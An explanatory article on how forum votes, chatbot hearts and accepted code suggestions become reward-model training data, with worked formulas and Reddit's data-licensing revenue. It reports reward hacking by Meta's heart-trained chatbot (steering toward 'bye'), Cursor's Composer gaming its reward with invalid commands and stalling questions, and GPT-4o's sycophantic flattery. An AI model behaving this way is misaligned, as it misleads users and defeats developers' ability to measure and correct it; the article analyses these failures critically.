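# Votes and reactions as AI training data: licensing, consent and platform control

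## What votes and reactions are as training data, and who holds them

A reaction is any recorded sign of a person's approval or disapproval, such as an upvote on a forum, a like on a social network, a thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, or a line of suggested code that a programmer keeps. Websites first collected reactions to decide which posts to show at the top of a page. In the early 2020s AI developers began using them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to write from text, but text alone does not teach them which of several possible answers people prefer, so developers also need records of people's choices. Any busy website or app collects such records as people use it, and the company that runs it largely decides who else can use them.

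### How a model learns from preferences

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue a passage but often cannot answer a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only this first training supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about state governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

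The further training, in its classic form, has three steps. First, the developer shows the model examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it the form of a reply. Next, people compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these records, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score predicting how much people will like it. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program shifts the first model towards the kind of answer that scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is one of the main tools of alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers, users or the public intend. Developers also reward models for solving maths problems whose answers a program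 can check, and use AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons in place of people.

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out, so a person can supply preference data with a click. The preferred answer doesn't have to be correct, only better than the alternatives. This makes votes attractive as training data. A question on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, may have five answers with different vote totals, which gives developers a set of comparisons they didn't have to commission. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two datasets that researchers built from votes in this way. It classifies both as relying on a rule of thumb, that people prefer the answer with more upvotes, rather than as direct human feedback. The voters need not have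 compared the two answers, or even read both.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Upvotes and thumbs-downs are explicit feedback, which people give in order to judge something. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer treats as a judgement even though the person didn't intend it as one, such as copying an answer, rewriting it or giving up on the conversation. For example, a programmer accepts a suggested line of code in order to use it, but the tool's developer can treat that as approval.

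Researchers differ on where to draw the line between explicit and implicit feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes heart reactions in the company's chatbot, Meta AI, as implicit, though someone who presses and holds a message to choose a heart is surely judging it. Remarks inside a chat are harder to classify. "That's the wrong library" is a judgement, while asking the same question again in other words may be only an indirect sign of one.

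Explicit feedback is easy to interpret but scarce. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, but its value is disputed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) mined users' follow-up remarks from two collections of chat logs and found that using the content of the remarks improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

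Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think such tests underestimate the signal. They asked two models to revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it; the smaller one did so in 53% and 26%. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint worked, an AI judge picked that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Studies that rely on such judges will miss real improvements.

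The argument is good, but the real-world numbers are not very reliable. Human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a revision had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Revising one answer in response to a known complaint is also much easier than training a model on many complaints. The same study found that only about half of the complaints would apply to anyone else asking the question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has not found a fault in the recipe.

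### Four sources of reactions and their holders

Forums and social networks have the oldest and most visible collections of votes. The platforms hold these votes because they are stored on the platforms' own servers. Their use as training data is limited because they rate things that people wrote. According to Lambert, preference data works best when the answers being compared come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways. Votes on human posts can teach a reward model a good deal about what people like in general, but they cannot identify the faults specific to a particular chatbot.

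Companies that run AI products are better placed, since their users react to the model's own answers and the company keeps the reactions. OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT on a small share of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. But a reaction records what pleased someone at that moment, which is a narrower measure than whether the answer was good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, alongside several other changes. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably made things worse.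 Meta had a milder version of this problem. Training on hearts raised the rate of hearts by up to 28% in a live test, but Han and colleagues found that giving them too much weight produced a model that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

Coding tools collect reactions at a different scale. Nobody without a widely used code editor could gather the data that Cursor does. Its Tab feature, which suggests the programmer's next change, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain that Cursor counts an accepted suggestion as a reward and a rejected one as a penalty, without a separate reward model. Cursor then releases a new version to users within about two hours to gather the next round of reactions. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher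 rate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, measure the progress of Cursor's coding agent, Composer, by whether its edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

A third source is public sites where people go to compare models. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks one or declares a tie. The site's operator holds the votes. Each vote directly compares two answers the voter saw, so a developer doesn't need to infer a preference from vote totals.

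Paid annotators are the fourth source, and the only one that a developer without users can order. The developer usually goes through a vendor, which recruits annotators and gives them detailed written instructions. Lambert outlines a small contract of around $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks and a larger share of the early batches discarded. Vendors are short of capacity and tend to serve big or famous customers first. The buyer gets the data, but the default terms often forbid publishing it. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data and the methods for collecting it. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators following a rulebook may not share the priorities of the people who will use the model.

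### The public score and the private record

A vote on a forum adds to a public score, the total of upvotes minus downvotes, and leaves a record of who voted, in which direction, when, and what was on the screen. At least part of this record must exist on a site that lets people withdraw their votes, as Reddit does, because the site has to store who cast each one. Outsiders do not get this record. Stack Exchange has long offered the public a searchable copy of its databases, but Stack Overflow (2016), the company behind the network, listed voting behaviour and users' e-mail addresses among the "sensitive things" it leaves out.

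Researchers have had to build their own tools to study how people vote. For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger persuaded 309 Reddit users to install a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes for a year. The users voted on 41,540 posts, and for 73% of them they had opened neither the content nor the comments first. They were also about four times as likely to interact with the first post in a list as with the tenth. A post's score therefore partly reflects its headline and its position in the list.

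The 73% figure may not generalize well, because the participants were volunteers and it covers only posts. Reddit posts often consist of a headline and a link, whereas developers looking for preference data mostly want answers and comments, whose text voters can normally see. The effect of placement is harder to dismiss. A platform can correct for it if it logs what it showed each voter. These private logs make the platform's data better for training, but developers who get access only to posts and their scores don't receive the logs and can't make the correction.

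### What each party wants

Five parties have a stake in a forum vote. The person reacting mostly wants something immediate, such as moving a useful answer up the page or a rude one down, and may well want the vote to stay private. The author of the post wants readers and a good reputation on the site, and perhaps credit or a share of the money if the post ends up in a training set. The platform needs reactions to rank its pages, so it has to keep people voting. The reactions are also an asset that it can use, sell or withhold. The AI developer wants a large supply of clean data at a tolerable price, without being sued. Outside researchers want records detailed enough to check what the platform and the developer are doing, but they usually have to rely on whatever the platform chooses to publish.

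These parties have very unequal power. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) observe that the people who create training data in general cannot stop developers from using it. Threatening to withhold one's own contribution achieves nothing, because a few data points make no real difference to the finished model. The same reasoning applies to a single vote, which is about as small as a contribution can be.

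### One upvote, from click to training

Readers of a question-and-answer site can choose whether to upvote an answer and can take the vote back later, but they have little direct control beyond that. The site even decides whether a click counts. According to an answer on Meta Stack Exchange, when a visitor who is not signed in clicks a voting arrow on Stack Exchange, the site stores the click as feedback for its statistics, but the click doesn't affect anyone's reputation.

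If the vote counts, the platform records it under the reader's account and adds one to the score. Most decisions about access to the data come at this stage, and the platform makes nearly all of them. It can train its own models on the full record. It can display the score on the page, where outsiders may scrape it (collect it automatically), and it can try to block them with technical barriers and terms of service. It can provide scores through an API, an interface through which outside software requests structured data, and charge for the service. Or it can sign a data licence, a contract that lets an AI developer access and use the data, usually for money, as Reddit has done. The answer's author had a say when agreeing to the site's terms and posting, and any later say depends on copyright law. Courts and regulators can prohibit some of these kinds of access or require the platform to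 allow one.

The developer may discard the scores and keep only the text, as anyone would when training a model just to predict words. If it wants preference data, it pairs the answer with another answer to the same question and marks the one with more votes as preferred. The reader's upvote changes that label only if it breaks a tie or raises the answer's score past a minimum the developer has set. The developer then trains a reward model on this pair and many others.

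A reaction inside an AI product takes a much shorter path to becoming training data, because the platform and developer are often the same company and the "author" is the model. For example, GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, has trained on data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, since 24 April 2026. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* confirms the date. The data includes the suggestions users accept or modify and their thumbs ratings. GitHub can use this data unless they opt out, but the programme excludes Business and Enterprise customers. GitHub may pass the data to its corporate affiliates, including Microsoft, and says it will not share it with third-party AI model providers.

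## How votes and reactions are turned into a training signal

The standard way to train a reward model uses pairs of answers to the same question, one that people preferred and one they liked less. Forum votes give each answer a score, so a developer using them has to decide when a difference in score counts as a preference. Makers of chatbots and code editors have a different problem, because their users usually see one answer at a time and either react to it or move on.

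### Pairs from Reddit

The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset* (SHP; Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts one comment as preferred over another only if it scored higher and was posted later. A comment posted in the first few minutes can collect votes for hours before a better one appears, so its higher score may only mean that more people saw it. A later comment has had less time to attract readers, so a head start can't explain its lead. SHP leaves out pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher, because the cause could be either quality or the head start.

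One line in the dataset's documentation reverses the time condition, requiring the winner to be written "no later than" the loser, and *Data Checklist* (2024), a study of what models can learn from such datasets, repeats it. This must be a mistake, because the documentation explains the reasoning for the opposite rule at length, and the data include a field for how many seconds after the loser the winner appeared. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which still trains models on four of SHP's forums, states the condition correctly.

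SHP contains about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, on subjects from baking to legal advice. Its makers chose large forums where people ask questions and value helpful replies. They kept only unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10. Both comments in a pair needed a score of at least 2, which means one more upvote than downvotes, because Reddit starts every comment at 1. They excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question. They also took at most 50 comments from any post, since a few very popular threads would otherwise supply much of the data.

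The time rule is sensible, but it has a drawback. The winner in every pair is the later comment, so a reward model will treat anything typical of late comments as something people prefer. Late commenters can, for instance, read the earlier answers and borrow from them, and they may write longer answers. *Data Checklist* found that length provides more information about which answer won in SHP than in a comparable dataset where paid workers rated a model's answers. It used a measure of usable information from *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021), the paper SHP's makers ask users to cite. Length was not the only signal, as pairs of equal length still contained something to learn from. Nobody has shown that the time rule causes the length effect, and voters may just like longer answers.

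A model trained on all of SHP picks the winning comment 72–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the misses are probably close contests. The Stanford team found, for the cooking forum, that training only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score improved accuracy on most test pairs, despite leaving less data. *VPO* (2024) keeps the close pairs but uses the two scores to estimate the probability that the winner is really better, and trains towards that probability instead of towards certainty.

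### Pairs from Stack Exchange

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer.

An answer with negative upvotes gets a score of −1, so "upvotes" here must mean upvotes minus downvotes. For each question, two answers with different scores were sampled, and the higher-scoring one was marked as better. Questions whose answers all had the same score were skipped.

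The logarithm raises an answer's score by about one point each time its upvotes double. Answers with 100 and 150 upvotes both score 7, so they form no pair, while answers with 1 and 3 upvotes score 1 and 2, so they do form one. This is reasonable, since the difference between 100 and 150 upvotes may be due to traffic. Acceptance adds one point, about the same as doubling the upvotes. An accepted answer with 3 upvotes therefore scores 3 and beats an unaccepted answer with 4 upvotes, which scores 2. On a popular question, the extra point is worth far more votes, though it still records the opinion of one person, who may have accepted the first answer that worked.

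The rule doesn't account for when an answer was posted. Rounding removes small leads, but an answer posted a day earlier can easily have twice the votes of a better one. Askell and colleagues also built pairs from Reddit, where they treated the comment with more upvotes as the better one, regardless of which was posted first. The Stanford team's objection applies to both the rule and the Reddit pairs.

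These datasets contained 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism. Askell and colleagues used them for an intermediate stage of training, before fine-tuning the preference model on a much smaller set of comparisons suited to the task. This stage helped most when the smaller set had only about 500 pairs, and it didn't help models below roughly a billion parameters.

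They also found that training the model to label one answer good and the other bad worked better than training it to rank them, raising final accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suggest that a ranking learned from one source may conflict with the ranking the model has to learn later, so the model must unlearn the first ranking. On this evidence, public votes are useful for the first stage of training a reward model but are a poor substitute for comparisons made for the purpose.

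### From a pair to a reward

Most reward models turn pairs into scores with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The model gives each answer a number, its reward r. If d is the gap between two answers, r(A) − r(B), the formula gives the probability that people prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When the data name A as the winner, the training penalty, or loss, is

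loss = −ln P(A preferred to B)

The loss is close to zero when the model assigns a high probability to the preference recorded in the data, and large when it assigns that preference a very low probability. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose someone asks a cooking forum how to rescue a split sauce. Comment B is posted at 9:00 and ends up with a score of 12. Comment A is posted at 11:30 and ends up with a score of 40. Because A is later and has the higher score, SHP's rule yields one pair, with A preferred. (If the scores were swapped, SHP would contain no pair, while the Reddit rule of Askell and colleagues would make B the winner.) A partly trained reward model assigns A a reward of 2.1 and B a reward of 0.6. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82,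 or about 0.20.

With no gap, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the model ranked the two comments the wrong way round, with a gap of −1.5, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The strength of the correction is 1 minus the probability, so it is 0.82 for the mistaken model and 0.18 for the correct one. A reward model therefore learns most from the pairs it gets wrong. This is efficient when the labels are right, but when votes mislabel a pair, the correction is also large.

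The formula does not include the scores of 40 and 12, so a one-vote lead counts as much as a 28-vote lead unless the developer filters or weights the pairs. It uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. It also gives each answer to a question a single number. If beginners on a forum like short recipes and professionals like chemistry, the reward will settle somewhere between the two preferences, depending on which group votes more. Because of this single-number limit, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) treats the formula as a special case of a more general one.

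### Hearts at Meta

A heart rates a single chatbot answer, with no second answer to compare it with, so Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They first checked which reaction was worth predicting. New Meta AI users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, while thumbs-downs went with lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot are likely both to send it hearts and to come back.

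The training set had a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. Because so few messages get a heart, the researchers raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. To measure how much accuracy they lost by training without pairs, they took an existing set of paired comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and trained a reward model on the resulting good and bad labels. This model was only 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. That is encouraging, but the labels came from people who had seen both answers, while someone who sends a heart has seen only one.

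Across ten versions of the chatbot, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model. They used the same weights on helpfulness and safety in all three but varied the weight on predicted hearts. They tested the models on users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
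|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate version's gain is much less certain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%. The aggressive version's helpfulness score is 0.25 below the baseline's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to people preferring the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, a modest but real loss for the average answer. Han and colleagues describe the loss as 16%, but a percentage means little on a scale without a natural zero.

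In the live test, answers became more cheerful, and the gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users often send a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one, so ending the conversation was an easy way to raise the predicted score. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Han and colleagues concluded that hearts were useful mainly for tone.

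Another team at Meta gave reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried to predict hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written complaints, and whether the user would continue chatting within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept only the predictors of thumbs-ups and continued chatting, and used them to help choose which generated answers to train on. The main reward was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on paid annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers.

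Over-training remained a risk even with annotators. A reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12 better 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Preference data also aged quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of the September batch but only 57.2% of October's, so a store of old votes may be worth less than its size suggests. The goal throughout was engagement, which seven of eight public releases raised, but people can chat more without benefiting from it.

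### Accepted code, ignored code

Cursor's reward for code suggestions is simpler. Jackson and colleagues explain it with an example in which the company wants its Tab model to show a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

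0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero exactly when p is above 25%, so the model earns the most reward by making no suggestion otherwise. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion. The training program makes suggestions that earned a high reward more likely and the others less likely. This calculation works only on suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions often.

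Cursor reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. Reducing interruptions was the goal, and it is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

A reward like this needs a definition of rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, an open imitation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even when they are still checking the code.

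Cursor has since extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, and that in a live test the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often while dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

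Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition can fail, because a programmer will keep an edit with a bug in it until somebody notices the bug.

### What silence means

Ignoring a code suggestion is fairly good evidence against it, but not reacting to a chat reply is much weaker evidence. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses copying as an example. People copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a reply in a friendly conversation, even one they enjoyed. If a developer treats every uncopied answer as a bad one, the reward model will learn to favour the kind of answer people copy.

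They model a copy as the product of two factors, whether the user likes the answer and whether the user acts on it. An answer may therefore go uncopied because the user didn't like it, didn't act, or both. Their method trains one model to estimate how likely the user is to like the answer and another to estimate how likely the user is to act, then uses both estimates to calculate how probable each explanation for a missing copy is. On UltraFeedback, a standard dataset whose ratings come from GPT-4 and not from people, the reward model explained 52% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 15% when every uncopied answer counted as bad. On HelpSteer, another standard dataset, the figures were 31% and 12%.

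The researchers simulated all of this feedback by taking datasets with known ratings and hiding some of the positive ones. Real logs are harder to interpret because copies alone don't determine the two factors. If users copy an answer 10% of the time, that could mean that one in ten likes it and all of those copy it, or that everyone likes it but only one in ten copies it. The paper's proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct, which a developer can't check from the logs.

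One response is to collect more detailed data on users' behaviour. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that adding implicit feedback, especially mouse movements, greatly improved how well reward models predicted people's choices. The study used 695 comparisons and 248 single ratings, too few to show whether the method would work across a product with millions of users, many of them on phones without a mouse.

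### Votes that follow other votes

People on a forum can usually see how others have voted, and this affects their own votes. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes a randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers altered the ratings of 101,281 comments at random, according to MIT News, so any later difference between the groups had to come from the alteration rather than the quality of the comments. A comment with an artificially raised rating was 32% more likely to get a positive rating from the next person who saw it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Lowered ratings had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

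SHP's time rule does not prevent this. A late comment that happens to get two quick upvotes may attract more because of them and end up ahead of an earlier comment that is just as good. The Stanford team acknowledges the problem in its documentation and suggests using only pairs with a large difference in score. This should help, since a 25% boost can reverse a close contest but will rarely leave one comment with twice the other's score. However, 25% is an average, and a few comments may gain much more.

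The effect may also vary by forum. Muchnik and colleagues found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence then at Microsoft, questioned whether the bias towards positive votes was specific to that site or common to social feedback in general. The 25% figure can't be assumed to hold for Stack Exchange, where voters have different habits.

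Exposure is a separate source of error. Glenski and colleagues found with their browser extension that Reddit users interact far more with posts at the top of a list. When comments are ranked by score, one near the top gets more readers, and some of them vote for it, which keeps it near the top even if no voter looks at the score. SHP's rule deals with the advantage of being posted early but not with that of being high on the page.

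Even an honest vote reflects the standards of a particular community. Moderators of Reddit's history forum expect answers to cite sources, so a high score there is some evidence of accuracy, while elsewhere it may reflect a good joke. The Stanford team warns that a model trained on the cooking forum will do badly on a forum about cars. Accuracy on individual forums ranged from 65% to 80%. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries, and a reward model trained on their votes will shape the resulting chatbot to their tastes, whoever uses it.

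Some votes are dishonest. Aral warned that marketers and political operatives could inflate ratings, and the experiment suggests that false upvotes would work better than false downvotes, because other users tend to add to the former and undo the latter. Someone could influence a future model in the same way, by upvoting the comments they want it to imitate. How often this happens is unknown, and a developer who has only the final score can't tell whether it was manipulated.

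### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

Reactions can mislead even when they are sincere, independent and about the answer being rated, because people like being agreed with. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, flattered users.

OpenAI's checks failed to catch the sycophancy that its training had produced. According to its post-mortem, the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI decided to release the model on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' unease. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed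 the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published a test that removes only the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

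The trial on users could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured users' approval, which the model had been partly trained on. Meta's 0.95 correlation has the same limitation, since it shows that the company can predict hearts but not whether a heart marks a good answer. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when its metrics look good.

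### What private records could correct

A platform's own logs could correct many of the problems with public scores. In the split sauce example, comment A scored 40 and comment B scored 12, and SHP's rule made A the winner. Suppose the logs show that the post became popular at noon, when A was already at the top of the page, and that 5,000 people saw A while only 600 scrolled down to B. Reddit gives every comment one point automatically, so A gained 39 votes from 5,000 readers, or about 0.8%, and B gained 11 from 600, or about 1.8%. By that measure, B was the better comment and the public data rank the two in the wrong order.

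Readers who scroll that far may be more inclined to vote, so the platform would still need to adjust for position. It can do this reliably by showing comments in random order to a small share of readers and measuring how much each position affects votes. It can also hide the scores from some readers to measure herding, or use the time of each vote to work out what score the voter saw.

A platform that knows who cast each vote can also discount groups of accounts that always vote together. It can stop a few very active people from deciding what counts as a good answer, and it can train separate reward models for beginners and professionals instead of averaging them. It can also find people who upvoted one answer to a question and downvoted another, which is much closer to a real comparison than two totals from different groups of voters. Even without voter identities, separate counts of upvotes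 and downvotes would help. On Reddit, a comment with 500 upvotes and 490 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, but only the first is controversial.

Chatbot companies collect equivalent data from their own products. They know which answers a user saw and ignored, and they can randomly show different answers to similar users, so they can avoid some of the guesswork in Wang and colleagues' method. Forums may or may not make such corrections before they train on votes or supply them to others, and a buyer who receives only posts and scores cannot check.

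Even a complete log is not enough to correct for what voters didn't know or didn't care about, so a confident wrong answer that pleased everyone who read it will still look excellent.

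## What platforms sell in a data licence, and for how much

Data licences are private contracts, so outsiders have to piece their terms together from announcements, leaks and company accounts. Reddit is the best-documented seller of forum data. It signed its first large licences in early 2024, while preparing to list on the stock market, and now reports its revenue every quarter. Its income is therefore fairly well documented, but because the contracts are secret, there is little public information about which data buyers receive, including whether they get votes.

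### The terms

Reddit offers customers access to "historical and real-time data" from its platform, according to a February 2024 draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*. At the end of 2023, the archive held over one billion posts and over 16 billion comments. Companies can pay to use the API as a live stream of public discussion, for example to follow trends or for algorithmic trading, and AI developers can pay to train models on the data. Small non-commercial users could still use the API for free when the Google deal was announced, according to BetaNews' *Google can now train AI with Reddit posts*.

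An archive and a live feed contain different information about votes. Old threads have already received most of their votes, so an archive contains nearly final scores. A live feed delivers a new comment when its score is still 1, so a buyer has to request the comment again later to find out how readers judged it. Repeated requests show how the score changes, which gives some idea of when the votes arrived.

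Google's licence appears to permit a broad range of uses. Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* says that it will use the Data API to "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit's content. In return, Reddit gets money and can build features with Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI software. Hamilton (2024), in *Reddit has struck a $60m deal with Google*, noticed that Google emphasised showing Reddit threads in its products and played down training. The fee therefore can't be read as the price of training data alone.

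An unnamed person familiar with the deal told Hamilton that when users delete posts or other content, partners such as Google must delete them too. This can keep a deleted post out of the next training set, but it doesn't remove what an existing model has learned from it. Nobody has said publicly what happens when someone withdraws a vote. The post is still there with a slightly different score, and a buyer who never requests it again will keep the old score.

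Reddit's first large contracts ran for two to three years. It isn't public whether a buyer must destroy its copy of the data when a licence ends, or whether it can keep using models trained on that copy. This matters for an archive because a developer needs to read old threads only once.

The Google licence is evidently not exclusive, because Reddit made a similar deal with OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI got access to Reddit's Data API and agreed to become an advertising partner, while Reddit got to build features with OpenAI's models. Neither company disclosed the price. Three months earlier, Robison (2024) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held 8.7% of Reddit, and wondered whether that might help OpenAI get a deal.

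### What the buyers pay

The usual figure for Reddit's deal with Google is $60 million a year, which Reuters' *Exclusive-Reddit in AI content licensing deal with Google, sources say* (2024) attributes to one of three unnamed sources. Reddit's filings give only totals for its licences. Fortune (2024) reported from the public version of the prospectus that Reddit signed licences in January 2024 worth $203.0 million altogether and expected at least $66.4 million from them that year.

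These figures are consistent if Google's contract was among those signed in January and runs for three years. At $60 million a year, it would be worth $180 million of the $203.0 million total, leaving $23 million for the other customers. It would also make up most of the $66.4 million minimum for 2024. Reddit's licensing business would then have begun with one very large customer and a few small ones. The $203.0 million excludes the OpenAI deal, which came later.

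Reddit doesn't report licensing revenue separately. It divides its revenue into advertising and "other", which includes licensing along with things like Reddit Premium, a paid subscription. The annual figures below come from *3. Revenue* (Reddit, 2026), a note to its accounts. The quarterly figures come from the July earnings call on Reddit's second-quarter results (Reddit, 2026) and from *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026).

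| Period | Total revenue | "Other" revenue | "Other" as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $804.0m | $15.2m | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $1,300.2m | $114.7m | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $2,202.5m | $140.0m | 6.4% |
| April–June 2026 | $805m | $43m | 5.3% |
| July–September 2026 | $895m | $48m | 5.4% |

Reddit's "other" revenue jumped in 2024 because the big licences began. It has kept growing since then, but advertising has grown much faster, so licensing has become a smaller part of the business. Even so, Reddit now routinely tells investors that AI companies need its data.

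Licensing probably accounts for roughly 3% to 5% of Reddit's revenue. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, describes the "other" revenue category, which brought in $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, as primarily data licensing. In 2023, before the large contracts, that category averaged about $4 million a quarter. If subscriptions and the rest still bring in that much, licensing brought in about $44 million of the $48 million. A lower estimate comes from Reddit's statement at the end of 2025 that it expected to recognise $118.9 million in 2026 from contracts that originally ran for more than a year, mostly content licences. That averages about $30 million a quarter, but it leaves out shorter contracts and any signed since.

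The same accounts roughly limit how much OpenAI could be paying. "Other" revenue was $140.0 million in 2025, and subtracting Google's reported $60 million fee would leave $80 million for OpenAI, all the smaller licensees, and subscriptions. OpenAI may well pay about as much as Google, but it can't be paying several times more unless the reported Google figure is badly wrong.

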